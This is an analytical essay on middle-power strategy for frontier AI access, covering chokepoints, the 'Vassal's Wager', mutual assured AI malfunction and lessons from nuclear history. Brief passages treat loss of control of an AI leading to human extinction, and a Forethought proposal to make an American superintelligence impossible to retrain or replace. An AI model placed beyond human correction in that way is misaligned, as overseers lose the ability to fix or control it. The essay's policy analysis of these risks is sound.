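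In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers have learned to block distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so even China falls further behind. The best models have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and American security agencies want to limit who can use them. Allied governments may negotiate access for their agencies, but the public gets much less. For some middle powers, the best strategy is to supply something frontier developers need, or to find other leverage against being cut off.

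The same two variables suggest what to do in the other three worlds. If the premium is small, losing a supplier does little harm, and a country gains most by using AI well. When progress is slow, it can get ahead by helping firms and ministries adopt AI sooner than their competitors, which seems to be the idea behind Adopt for Advantage. When progress is fast, good models are plentiful, but an economy that reorganises slowly could lose whole industries, presumably the threat in Transform or Die. If the premium is large and progress is slow, the best systems are scarce but change slowly enough for governments to negotiate over who gets which version, so the sensible aim is a place in the upper tier.

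Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend adoption more generally, as the one AI race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. But they want governments to adopt frontier AI, and a country first needs access to it.

The two variables are not independent. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that if progress comes from ever more computing power, it will be fast and will also favour whoever has the most. The variables are also linked through the frontier lag, the number of months by which open models trail the best closed ones. If the best models doubled in capability every two years, an open model three months behind, like the best one in late 2026, would be only about 8 percent weaker. If they doubled every three months, the same lag would leave it half as capable. So when progress is fast, the premium can stay small only if followers keep shortening their lag,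 and a steady three-month lag doesn't show that a government can safely rely on open models.

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend investing in chokepoints in almost every future, especially those where AI threatens middle powers most. The hardware will be needed whichever models turn out best. When the premium is large, a country can trade a scarce component for access to models, and when it is small, the country still has a valuable export. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous futures. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both examples are successes chosen with hindsight, and a fair test would also count the governments that backed a component nobody ended up needing.

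### How a chokepoint gives leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the usual account of this kind of power. When many users depend on one hub, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks, whoever controls the hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut particular users out (the "chokepoint effect"). TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* treats computing power as almost a textbook case of both effects.

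A middle power that makes one component usually has only the chokepoint effect, the ability to cut others off. ASML can refuse to ship a lithography machine, but selling one doesn't let it see how people use the chips the machine makes. An American cloud company that hosts a ministry's AI system may be able to both cut off the service and see how the ministry uses it, depending on how well the ministry has protected its data. A trade of components for cloud access therefore leaves the middle power more exposed than its partner.

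Withholding a component works only if it hurts the buyer before the buyer can find a replacement, and if the seller can bear its own lost sales for at least as long. The harm builds up slowly because the buyer's existing machines keep running after deliveries stop. An embargo also gives the buyer a strong reason to develop its own supply, and even the threat of one may do so. A chokepoint is therefore more useful for discouraging a cut-off than for repeatedly demanding concessions.

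Chatham House recommends specialisation mainly to countries that already have industrial strengths. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, thinks an American alliance based on mutual technological leverage would be less sensitive to changes of political mood than one based on shared values. It would also be more conditional, lasting only as long as the allies kept producing something America wanted.

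### The Vassal's Wager

A much bleaker scenario comes from Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI, and concentrate on a future in which AI takes over the main work of AI research. The strongest AI then also improves fastest, and its owner's lead keeps growing. Every other strategic capability, including military power, follows from that lead. The superpowers therefore race to ASI in the hope of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The race has three possible outcomes:

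- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- A superpower that sees it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and starts a major war.
- Someone loses control of a very powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Middle powers are too weak to win the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) or to stop it alone. They may try what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower develops ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war along the way, and then respects its ally's sovereignty, which the ally would have no means to enforce. If a government gives the superpower a 60 percent chance of being first and an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the wager has about a 31 percent chance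 of succeeding.

That figure makes the wager look worse than it may be, because neutral countries face some of these dangers too. They would also suffer if an AI escaped control, and probably if the superpowers went to war. The decision depends on how much better a winner would treat its allies than neutral countries, and on how much the ally gains in the meantime from protection and access to AI. A bad wager can still be the best one available to a government acting alone. Amadori's group prefers collective action, and its paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty.

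Amadori and colleagues consider two ways in which a middle power might force the superpowers to stop, and doubt both. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the equipment to make them, but the superpowers would probably build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". A delay of that length could still decide the race if ASI were two years away, though it might change little if ASI were ten years away. Even in a short race, the threat is limited because existing chips would keep working.

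Amadori and Winter-Levy disagree less about chokepoints than they seem to, because they consider different demands. Winter-Levy and colleagues want a middle power to use its chokepoints to keep access to American models, which Washington can grant without giving up much. Amadori and colleagues ask whether the same chokepoints could make a superpower abandon a project that it believes will decide its future. A component can easily be important enough to secure access but not to stop such a project.

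A nuclear-armed middle power could also threaten a nuclear strike if a rival's AI became too dangerous. But AI improves gradually, so the threshold for attacking would be unclear, and a nuclear strike is too extreme to use in small steps. Rivals would have good reason to doubt that a government would start a nuclear war to stop a training run.

The same arsenal might still protect its owner's territory. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade another well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy every warhead at once in an extremely complex operation that it could never fully test, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the network.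 If Fearon is right, the winner Amadori describes would not dominate everyone. Britain and France would have some protection, though a small arsenal is easier to destroy than a large one. A middle power would have no such protection if it lacked both nuclear weapons and an ally willing to use them on its behalf.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe other doubts about whether one state could gain such a lead. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and espionage might soon erase an advantage. They still take the danger seriously, because fear of a disarming strike can make governments quick to attack even when the fear is mistaken. They also observe that China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, American policy could still avoid provoking what Amadori's scenario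 describes.

If AI stops improving before it can automate research, the scenario no longer applies, and Amadori and colleagues make fewer predictions. They still expect middle powers to lose influence if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, even a superpower, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and end with strikes on data centres. As Katzke and Futerman also argue, rivals have reason to attack a project that would let its owner dominate them. They have just as much reason to attack if they expect the leader to lose control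 of its AI.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to wreck a dangerous project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. They also recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never did so, which shows that a government can fear a rival's project and still hold back.

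Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the rival, and estimates a probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70 percent).
- If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If that happens, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

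Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plausible outcome can still be unlikely when it depends on several things going right.

One difficulty is detecting the leader's progress. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise the rival, and spies who can follow a project may still misjudge what it will lead to. The leader could also hide its work in underground data centres or spread it over many sites. Delaney replies that computing power is currently very concentrated, and that moving it would take time and money, which would give the rival a chance to catch up.

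A rival also has no obvious moment to act, because the leader can expand its data centres a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. A rival that threatens to act may not be believed, especially if it has issued empty "final warnings" before, as Delaney thinks China has. Delaney suggests addressing both problems through gradual escalation. A rival could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

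A middle power would find most of this harder. It would need spies inside the leading projects, the means to delay them by months, and some way to survive the response. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because Russia can't compete with them. The same reasoning applies to any state with no prospect of winning, but most such states have fewer weapons than Russia. A middle power with good hackers and a few nuclear missiles could begin with cyberattacks, but if those failed it would have few credible threats left, and one without nuclear weapons would have to rely on the superpower's restraint.

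A middle power might delay the leader's project through covert sabotage, but would find it hard to win concessions that way. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a victim may be unable to identify who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination, which makes retaliation difficult. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because a leader that doesn't know who is sabotaging its project doesn't know whose demands to meet.

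Smaller states can damage AI infrastructure. Gupta describes the first publicly confirmed military attacks on commercial AI infrastructure, Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres were in neighbouring countries. Delaying a frontier project spread across the American mainland would be much harder.

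The strikes are clearer evidence of the risk to host countries. If a state hosts a superpower's data centres in return for access to AI, the superpower's enemies may attack them. A small host such as Bahrain has little remote land on which to build the centres.

A middle power that built its own frontier system could also become a target of sabotage. Nobody would have much reason to sabotage the project while it was far behind, but both superpowers might if it came close to the frontier. They would also have less to fear from a middle power's retaliation than from each other's.

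### Import, build or bargain

These writers disagree about how a middle power should secure frontier AI. In early 2026, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argued for buying it. Small differences in AI could decide which firms survive, just as microseconds do in high-speed trading. Governments with weak AI might not keep up with the legal challenges and official filings that others produce with better systems. They would also have to defend themselves against attackers using stolen models or open models close to the frontier.

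Leicht thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build such systems themselves, because they have too little capital, energy, computing power and talent, and no large AI revenues to reinvest. Their most ambitious projects would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. The European Council on Foreign Relations hopes that a different technical approach, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world, could reduce the cost of catching up. Leicht replies that scale also helps in the search for new approaches, and that the leading laboratories have repeatedly found them first.

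A failing national AI project might be worse than none, because ministers who have invested several hundred million in a domestic company have a reason to give it another year and to make public bodies use its products. Meanwhile, the country puts off securing anything better. Leicht would still give such companies limited support, as long as it did not hinder imports.

Ordinary subscriptions are also too insecure, in Leicht's view, because the supplier can change the terms at will. Governments should instead negotiate national agreements with several developers, and match their protection to the risk:

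| What the supplier might do | How the importer can protect itself |
|---|---|
| Raise prices or hold back the newest version | Use contracts and software that make it easy to change models |
| Ration computing power in a shortage | Buy from providers in several countries and keep some capacity at home |
| End the service | Run defence systems in secure national data centres and keep a weaker allied model as a fallback |

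No country can stockpile AI, so these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. The case for importing depends on the premise that complete cut-offs will remain rare because they would badly damage the exporter's reputation and companies.

The American cut-off of June 2026 weakened that premise, and Leicht responded with *The Moonshot*. Leicht says the US government was worried about cybersecurity at home and never seriously considered the effect on its allies. This is a problem for any strategy based on leverage, because a government that doesn't consider its allies' losses or the damage to its own reputation won't be deterred by them. Leicht still prefers access agreements, but now thinks an allied frontier project could become necessary if the best systems prove decisive and America remains unreliable.

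Reed, who interviewed Leicht, reports that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders, and thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American security to join reliably. Their absence would be a serious gap, because Britain would bring AI talent, and Japan and South Korea would bring semiconductor industries. Washington could also draw members away one at a time by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money and staff in advance, in a form they couldn't easily withdraw. The project depends on a coalition of democracies holding together under American pressure through several elections, which is untested.

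guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests trying something cheaper first. Middle powers could pool the chokepoints they already have and negotiate together for access. If the coalition collapsed, they would have learned that before spending $500 billion, and if it held but the bargain failed, they would already have the beginnings of an alliance. The plan has a cost in time, however. In a world of fast progress, a few years of negotiation could put the frontier out of reach.

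Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, published a more detailed plan for leverage and also advises against a separate frontier project. The plan assumes that the United States needs its allies to beat China. The allies should use this leverage while it lasts by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, using American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and investing in the companies that make it. They should also be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington refuses. Forethought concedes that this is far outside current politics. But without that willingness, the allies' threat to leave would not be credible, because they would have nowhere else to get frontier AI.

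Forethought also proposes kill switches, which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access after reaching superintelligence. This would give middle powers a version of MAIM that didn't depend on spies or missiles. It would require American consent, however, which the United States is least likely to give when it feels most secure. Forethought also suggests that the allies demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack them or violate their sovereignty. To make the refusal binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain or replace the system. That would mean permanently giving an AI some of its military and political power, which Forethought recognises Americans may find insane.

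If middle powers keep their leverage, Forethought hopes that access to AI will be enough to keep them prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States, and competition between AI companies should keep prices down. Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes a related arrangement in which American laboratories would provide models and European manufacturers would provide factories, data and expertise. Since each side would need the other, neither could easily take all the gains.

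In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this, arguing that such integration would extend Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing. A model built into a manufacturer's operations would learn the company's processes, prices and trade secrets while running on computers the company doesn't control. In a second essay in November, Caffarra explains that the gains from a partnership go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each could do without the other. Once a manufacturer has organised its factory around one model, it has no good alternative, and long-term contracts will not protect it as circumstances change.

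A simple bargaining calculation, which is not Caffarra's own, shows how this works. Suppose that a manufacturer and a laboratory together create a value of 100. Alone, the manufacturer could get *a* by using an open-weight model, and the laboratory could get *b* from other customers. If they split the extra value equally, the manufacturer receives

(100 + a − b) / 2

If the European company's alternative, *a*, is worth 70 and the laboratory's, *b*, is worth 10, the company gets 80. If integration then makes switching so expensive that *a* falls to 20, the company gets only 55. It would keep its 80 only if *b* also fell by 50, to a loss of 40. The mutual dependence Leicht describes therefore protects Europe only if American companies become as locked in as European ones. A laboratory with thousands of customers is unlikely to depend that much on any one of them, but European manufacturers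 might create that dependence by negotiating together.

Caffarra's historical example is the app store, where two companies set terms for some two million apps. The companies needed developers as a group but could replace any one of them. The example is a good warning about who captures the gains, although a machine-tool company with rare data is harder to replace than a typical app developer.

In a July 2026 position for the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, Caffarra called for European suppliers to win a growing share of European demand across all digital technology, without trying to exclude American firms. Nearly 500 technology companies support the foundation, and many of them would presumably benefit from such a shift. The position assumes that open-weight and European models are good enough for most industrial work. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*,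 agrees that much large-scale, repetitive work can move to such models, and that others would have less leverage over Europe if it could run them itself. But firms often need frontier models to train and check the weaker ones, and the cost of getting a weaker model to perform well can cancel the saving.

The frontier premium therefore matters in this dispute too. If the best open model were worth only 20 to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would get 55 before integrating anything, and avoiding integration would not give it a strong position. If open models are worth 70, the manufacturer has a real alternative that it could lose by integrating, and Caffarra's warning is most useful. Leicht's own advice to keep models interchangeable would preserve some of that alternative. Engineers could test whether a factory can follow this advice while giving a model access to all its operations, by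 measuring how long it takes to replace the model and how much output the factory loses.

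## The nuclear record on security, coercion and renunciation

No middle power has yet used a frontier AI system of its own as leverage in bargaining, so the scenario studies rely on hypothetical cases. The nuclear record provides eighty years of real decisions to examine.

### Threats backed by nuclear weapons

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) uses 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 to test whether such threats work better when the state making them has nuclear weapons. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, extends the analysis.

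Their dataset includes a case only if one state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force to get it, in words or through actions such as troop movements. Demands between states already at war do not count. A threat counts as successful if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force. The dataset includes threats from before 1945 to show how often threats worked when no state had nuclear weapons. Leaving them out gives similar results.

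Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded ten times and failed 41 times. The table compares their record with that of other states. Its last row comes from a separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, summarised in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017).

| What the study measured | Nuclear-armed states | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
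| Estimated chance of success, other factors being equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same estimate, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Success in winning territorial concessions | 35% | 36% |

The estimates in the third and fourth rows allow for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and any show of force. Chance could explain the 12-point gap in the third row, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that the bomb doesn't seem to help threats succeed, not that it makes them less effective. The result was the same under looser definitions of success, such as counting a threat that won only some of its demands or that led to fewer than 100 deaths among the target's people.

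Six of the 41 failures are South African demands in the 1980s that neighbouring countries stop helping the African National Congress (ANC). South Africa did not admit to having built nuclear weapons until 1993, so these cases are poor evidence about whether states can use a known arsenal to coerce others. Leaving them out raises the nuclear states' success rate only to 22 percent.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by what nuclear weapons can and can't do. A coercer usually wants something specific, such as a city, a canal or the release of hostages. A nuclear strike cannot capture the city or free the hostages, and may destroy them. When force could achieve the coercer's aim, conventional forces are usually enough. The coercer could still threaten a nuclear strike as punishment, but carrying it out would do the coercer great harm, because it could expect sanctions, hostile alliances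 and a rush by other states to arm. Its own survival is rarely at stake, so the target has good reason to doubt that it would accept these consequences. In 2001, for example, the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden despite America's overwhelming nuclear superiority. Nuclear strikes on Afghanistan would not have helped the Americans find him.

### Why another study found the opposite

In the same journal issue, Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) reported that the state with the larger arsenal is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. Kroenig argued that a state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one, and its opponent is more likely to back down. This is a theory of brinkmanship, in which states compete by letting a crisis become more dangerous, without having to threaten a deliberate nuclear strike.

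Kroenig's evidence is 20 crises from the International Crisis Behavior database, which records how each crisis ended for each state. A state can win such a crisis without coercing anyone. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, this appears in Kroenig's data as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington made no demands of Moscow and received no concessions. Crisis databases can also treat a military victory as a diplomatic one. Many studies code the 1991 Gulf War as a win for the United States, but Sechser and Fuhrmann consider the American ultimatum a failure because Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army drove it out.

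They also object to how Kroenig turned 20 crises into 52 observations. He divides each crisis into pairs of states and enters each pair twice, once from each side, so the Cuban missile crisis appears as an American victory and again as a Soviet defeat. He codes the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet success and counts the Soviet Union as having nuclear superiority over Britain and France, although the United States had promised to defend both. When Sechser and Fuhrmann included allies' arsenals, the effect of superiority disappeared. Higgins et al. reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and also found that the result did not hold under other reasonable choices of coding and statistical model.

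In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) in turn criticized the dataset Sechser and Fuhrmann use. Almost nothing in it predicts successful coercion except a show of force, and in 10 of 29 statistical models the challenger's nuclear weapons appear to be a handicap. Kroenig takes this as a sign that the data were badly coded, since weakness should not help a state coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders of weak states often have good reasons to defy strong ones, including their reputation and their popularity at home.

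The political scientist Kyle Beardsley suggests another possibility in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of the 2017 book. Stronger states may demand more. A government that would have asked for one border village without the bomb and asks for three with it may fail equally often and still be better off. Beardsley adds that states with difficult enemies or large ambitions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could hide a real benefit of having them. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states choose harder disputes, and found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. Those figures cannot show how much territory nuclear states asked for, or how they would have fared without the bomb.

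Even the best-known success, the Cuban missile crisis, is hard to classify. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as an American threat that worked. Beardsley points out that the Soviet Union also got American missiles removed from Turkey and assurances about Cuba's government, so someone who started the story earlier could call Moscow the successful coercer. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that there are several kinds of nuclear crisis, which follow different logics. That would explain why results change so much with the choice of cases.

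The data on threats suit the question of coercion better, because every case includes a threat. But a middle power can draw much the same conclusion from either study. If Kroenig is right, the state with the larger arsenal has the advantage, and a middle power facing a superpower will have the smaller one. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, even a nuclear monopoly over a neighbour doesn't help a state much in coercing it.

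### What the weapons do better

Both sides of this dispute think nuclear weapons are more useful for deterrence than for coercion. In their reply to Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann imagine thousands of Indian troops breaking through Pakistan's defences and marching on Islamabad. A Pakistani threat to strike New Delhi would be believable because Pakistan's survival would be at stake and it would have few conventional alternatives. They think this is why India is unlikely to launch a full-scale invasion. As a tool of coercion, however, Pakistan's nuclear weapons have not won it any territory in Kashmir.

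A small arsenal may be enough for deterrence. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that deterrence requires a force that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Beyond that point, they argue, more weapons add no security and give rivals a reason to build more of their own. They are criticizing American policy, but if they are right, a middle power can deter a much stronger state without trying to match it. It would be difficult to make a small force survivable, since a few missiles in known places may tempt an enemy to strike first.

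Their argument covers only attacks on a state's own homeland. Most middle powers that rely on nuclear deterrence depend on an ally's weapons, and Preble and Ruiz repeat the old question of whether the United States would really sacrifice Boston to protect Berlin. Such doubts helped persuade Britain and France to build their own weapons. An ally's protection costs far less than an arsenal, but it depends on the ally's decisions.

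Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack either. Nina Tannenwald, another reviewer in Trager and colleagues' roundtable, cites the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the Iraqi missiles fired at Israel in 1991. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, then ignored a British demand to leave. Both governments knew that Britain would not use nuclear weapons over a few islands. The evidence for deterrence is also weaker than the evidence against compellence, because cancelled invasions leave little trace.

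### Why most states that could build the bomb have not

In 1996 about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme, according to an estimate in Sagan (1996), *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*. Nine states have them today. The paper compares three explanations of why states build them or choose not to.

In the **security** account, a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat it cannot otherwise meet, and abstains when there is no such threat or a nuclear ally protects it. One state's bomb then gives another state a reason to build its own. China tested in 1964 and India in 1974, and Pakistan hurried to follow. Sagan objects that historians often start from the decision and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it.

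The **domestic-politics** account explains a nuclear programme by the interests of the scientists, officers and politicians who would benefit from it. Sagan thinks this account fits India better. India could have responded to China's test with a bomb of its own by the mid-to-late 1960s, but it waited ten years while factions argued. Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test with a small circle of advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their plans. Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular before the test, and public support for it rose by a third in the month after it.

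Sagan's third account concerns **norms**. Governments may want nuclear weapons because they believe a modern state should have them, which is also why poor countries run loss-making national airlines. These norms can change. In the 1960s France could regard the bomb as a mark of greatness, but by the 1990s people would have associated a new nuclear state with Iraq and North Korea.

The three accounts also give different reasons why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might work. The treaty can reassure a state that its neighbours are abstaining from nuclear weapons, it creates posts for domestic officials whose careers depend on compliance, and it can make abstention look respectable.

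*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (Farago, 2025) defends the security account. After the Chinese test, India's prime minister asked the superpowers for nuclear guarantees and told the country's chief nuclear scientist to reduce the time needed to make an explosive. China threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan, and the United States pressured India during the 1971 war. In Farago's view, these events settled the argument between the factions. The two accounts are compatible if threats gave the bomb's supporters their argument and Gandhi's troubles determined the timing.

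Argentina and Brazil are harder for the security account to explain. Argentina had just lost the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, which should have made it want a bomb more. Yet both countries wound down their programmes and announced in 1990 that they would abandon them. Sagan credits new civilian governments, whose supporters in banking and export industries wanted access to world markets. Farago replies that the war still mattered because the defeat helped bring down the Argentine junta, but this effect came through a change of government, which is close to Sagan's explanation.

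### Four countries that gave something up

**South Africa** is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It made six between 1980 and 1989 and stored them in pieces. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the weapons, and perhaps test one, hoping to frighten the United States into helping. President F. W. de Klerk later said that the Soviet threat had justified the programme and that the end of the Cold War had removed the need for it.

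The dates fit this story badly. Research began in 1971, and the government approved the first devices in 1974, before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which suggests nobody had planned it as a weapon. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs soon after becoming president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials then burned the programme's records. Sagan infers that the outgoing white government did not want the ANC to inherit the bomb. Farago calls that a security motive too, but if fear of the next government counts as national security, the security account seems able to explain almost any decision.

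South Africa received no specific compensation for giving up its nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1991, and its international isolation ended mainly because apartheid ended. No foreign power has attacked it since.

**Ukraine** had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, often described as the world's third-largest arsenal. Moscow controlled the codes and command systems for launching the weapons, so Ukraine could not fire them and had no working deterrent against Russia to give away, though people often assume it did. It might have gained control in time, as it had skilled engineers and a major missile factory. But it would still have needed its own command system and facilities to service and eventually replace the warheads, and it would have had to pay for all this during an economic collapse, with Russia and the United States both opposed. Ukraine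 gave up a chance to build a deterrent, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

In return, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, financial help with dismantling, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Farago stresses that Ukraine insisted on such assurances in an international document. They did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

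Libya bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and a warhead design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It never had a bomb, and most of the equipment was not yet working when Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give it all up in December 2003. The United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations, and Western oil companies returned. In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in a Libyan uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

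**North Korea** had a reactor that could produce plutonium when it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in 1994. It promised to freeze and gradually dismantle its programme in exchange for fuel oil, two civilian reactors, relief from sanctions and normal relations. Farago argues that Kim Jong-il accepted this against the army's advice because the economy was collapsing and the regime needed help to survive. Both sides fell behind on their promises, and the deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Nobody has invaded the country, and its people have remained poor and isolated.

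Four cases cannot establish that nuclear weapons prevent attack, even though foreign forces attacked Ukraine and Libya after they disarmed and left North Korea alone after it armed. North Korea was also safe from invasion before its first nuclear test in 2006, in part because its artillery could devastate Seoul. Libya was many years from a usable weapon in 2003, and might not have had one by 2011. South Africa disarmed as its regional wars were ending, whereas Ukraine had a large neighbour that later decided to take its land. The cases better support the narrower lesson that Ukraine and Libya gave up something they could not easily get back and received promises that other governments could break.

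### Stopping short of a bomb

Latency is the ability to quickly produce a capability one doesn't yet have. A latent nuclear state can ask for aid, protection or relief from sanctions in return for going no further. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that this kind of bargaining works best at an intermediate stage, because a state that has barely begun can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one that has almost finished can make the threat but few will believe its promise to stop.

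A simple calculation, which is not Volpe's, shows why the middle is best. Suppose that as the programme advances, the chance that others believe the threat rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the chance that they believe the promise falls steadily from 1 to 0. If the two are independent, the chance that they believe both peaks at the halfway point, where it is still only one in four.

North Korea's bargain in 1994 fits the theory fairly well, because it had a working reactor and still had something to give up. Its position was also dangerous, since the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor and held back partly because it feared what would happen to Seoul. Other programmes had less protection. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iran had uranium close to weapons grade,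 but American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not building a weapon.

A state faces its greatest danger while it is building its first nuclear weapon, because its rivals have a reason to attack before the weapon is ready and it can't yet use the weapon to deter them. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction starts from the same problem. Conventional forces or a strong ally can protect a state while it builds, but the states that most want a bomb often have neither.

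### What a small arsenal costs

Early estimates of what nuclear weapons would cost were unreliable. In the 1960s Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million. Sagan notes that this figure left out the reactors, the plutonium separation plants and the scientists who would be diverted from other projects.

Even a modest nuclear arsenal is expensive. Britain has about 225 warheads and four submarines to carry them, so that one can always be at sea. The campaign group ICAN estimated British spending on nuclear weapons at $10.4 billion in 2024. The government has budgeted £31 billion for four replacement submarines, with another £10 billion in reserve. In 2023 the National Audit Office reported that the Ministry of Defence expected its nuclear programmes to cost £117.8 billion over ten years, more than a third of its planned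 spending on equipment. The £117.8 billion includes nuclear-powered submarines that carry no nuclear weapons.

Few of these costs depend on the number of warheads. Britain would need almost the same submarines, crews, bases and factories for half as many warheads. It saves money by drawing its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, which maintains them in Georgia. A middle power can therefore own a nuclear deterrent and still depend on a supplier. British leaders can order a launch without American permission, but they could not keep the force going for long without American help.

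### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear threats fail partly because carrying them out would be so damaging to the coercer. This doesn't apply to most weapons-relevant AI. States already use drones and cyberattacks without provoking the reaction that a nuclear strike would, so threats to use them are more believable, but also much less frightening. The other half of Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation, that nuclear weapons can't occupy territory, applies better to AI. Software that finds flaws in a bank's network can't occupy territory either.

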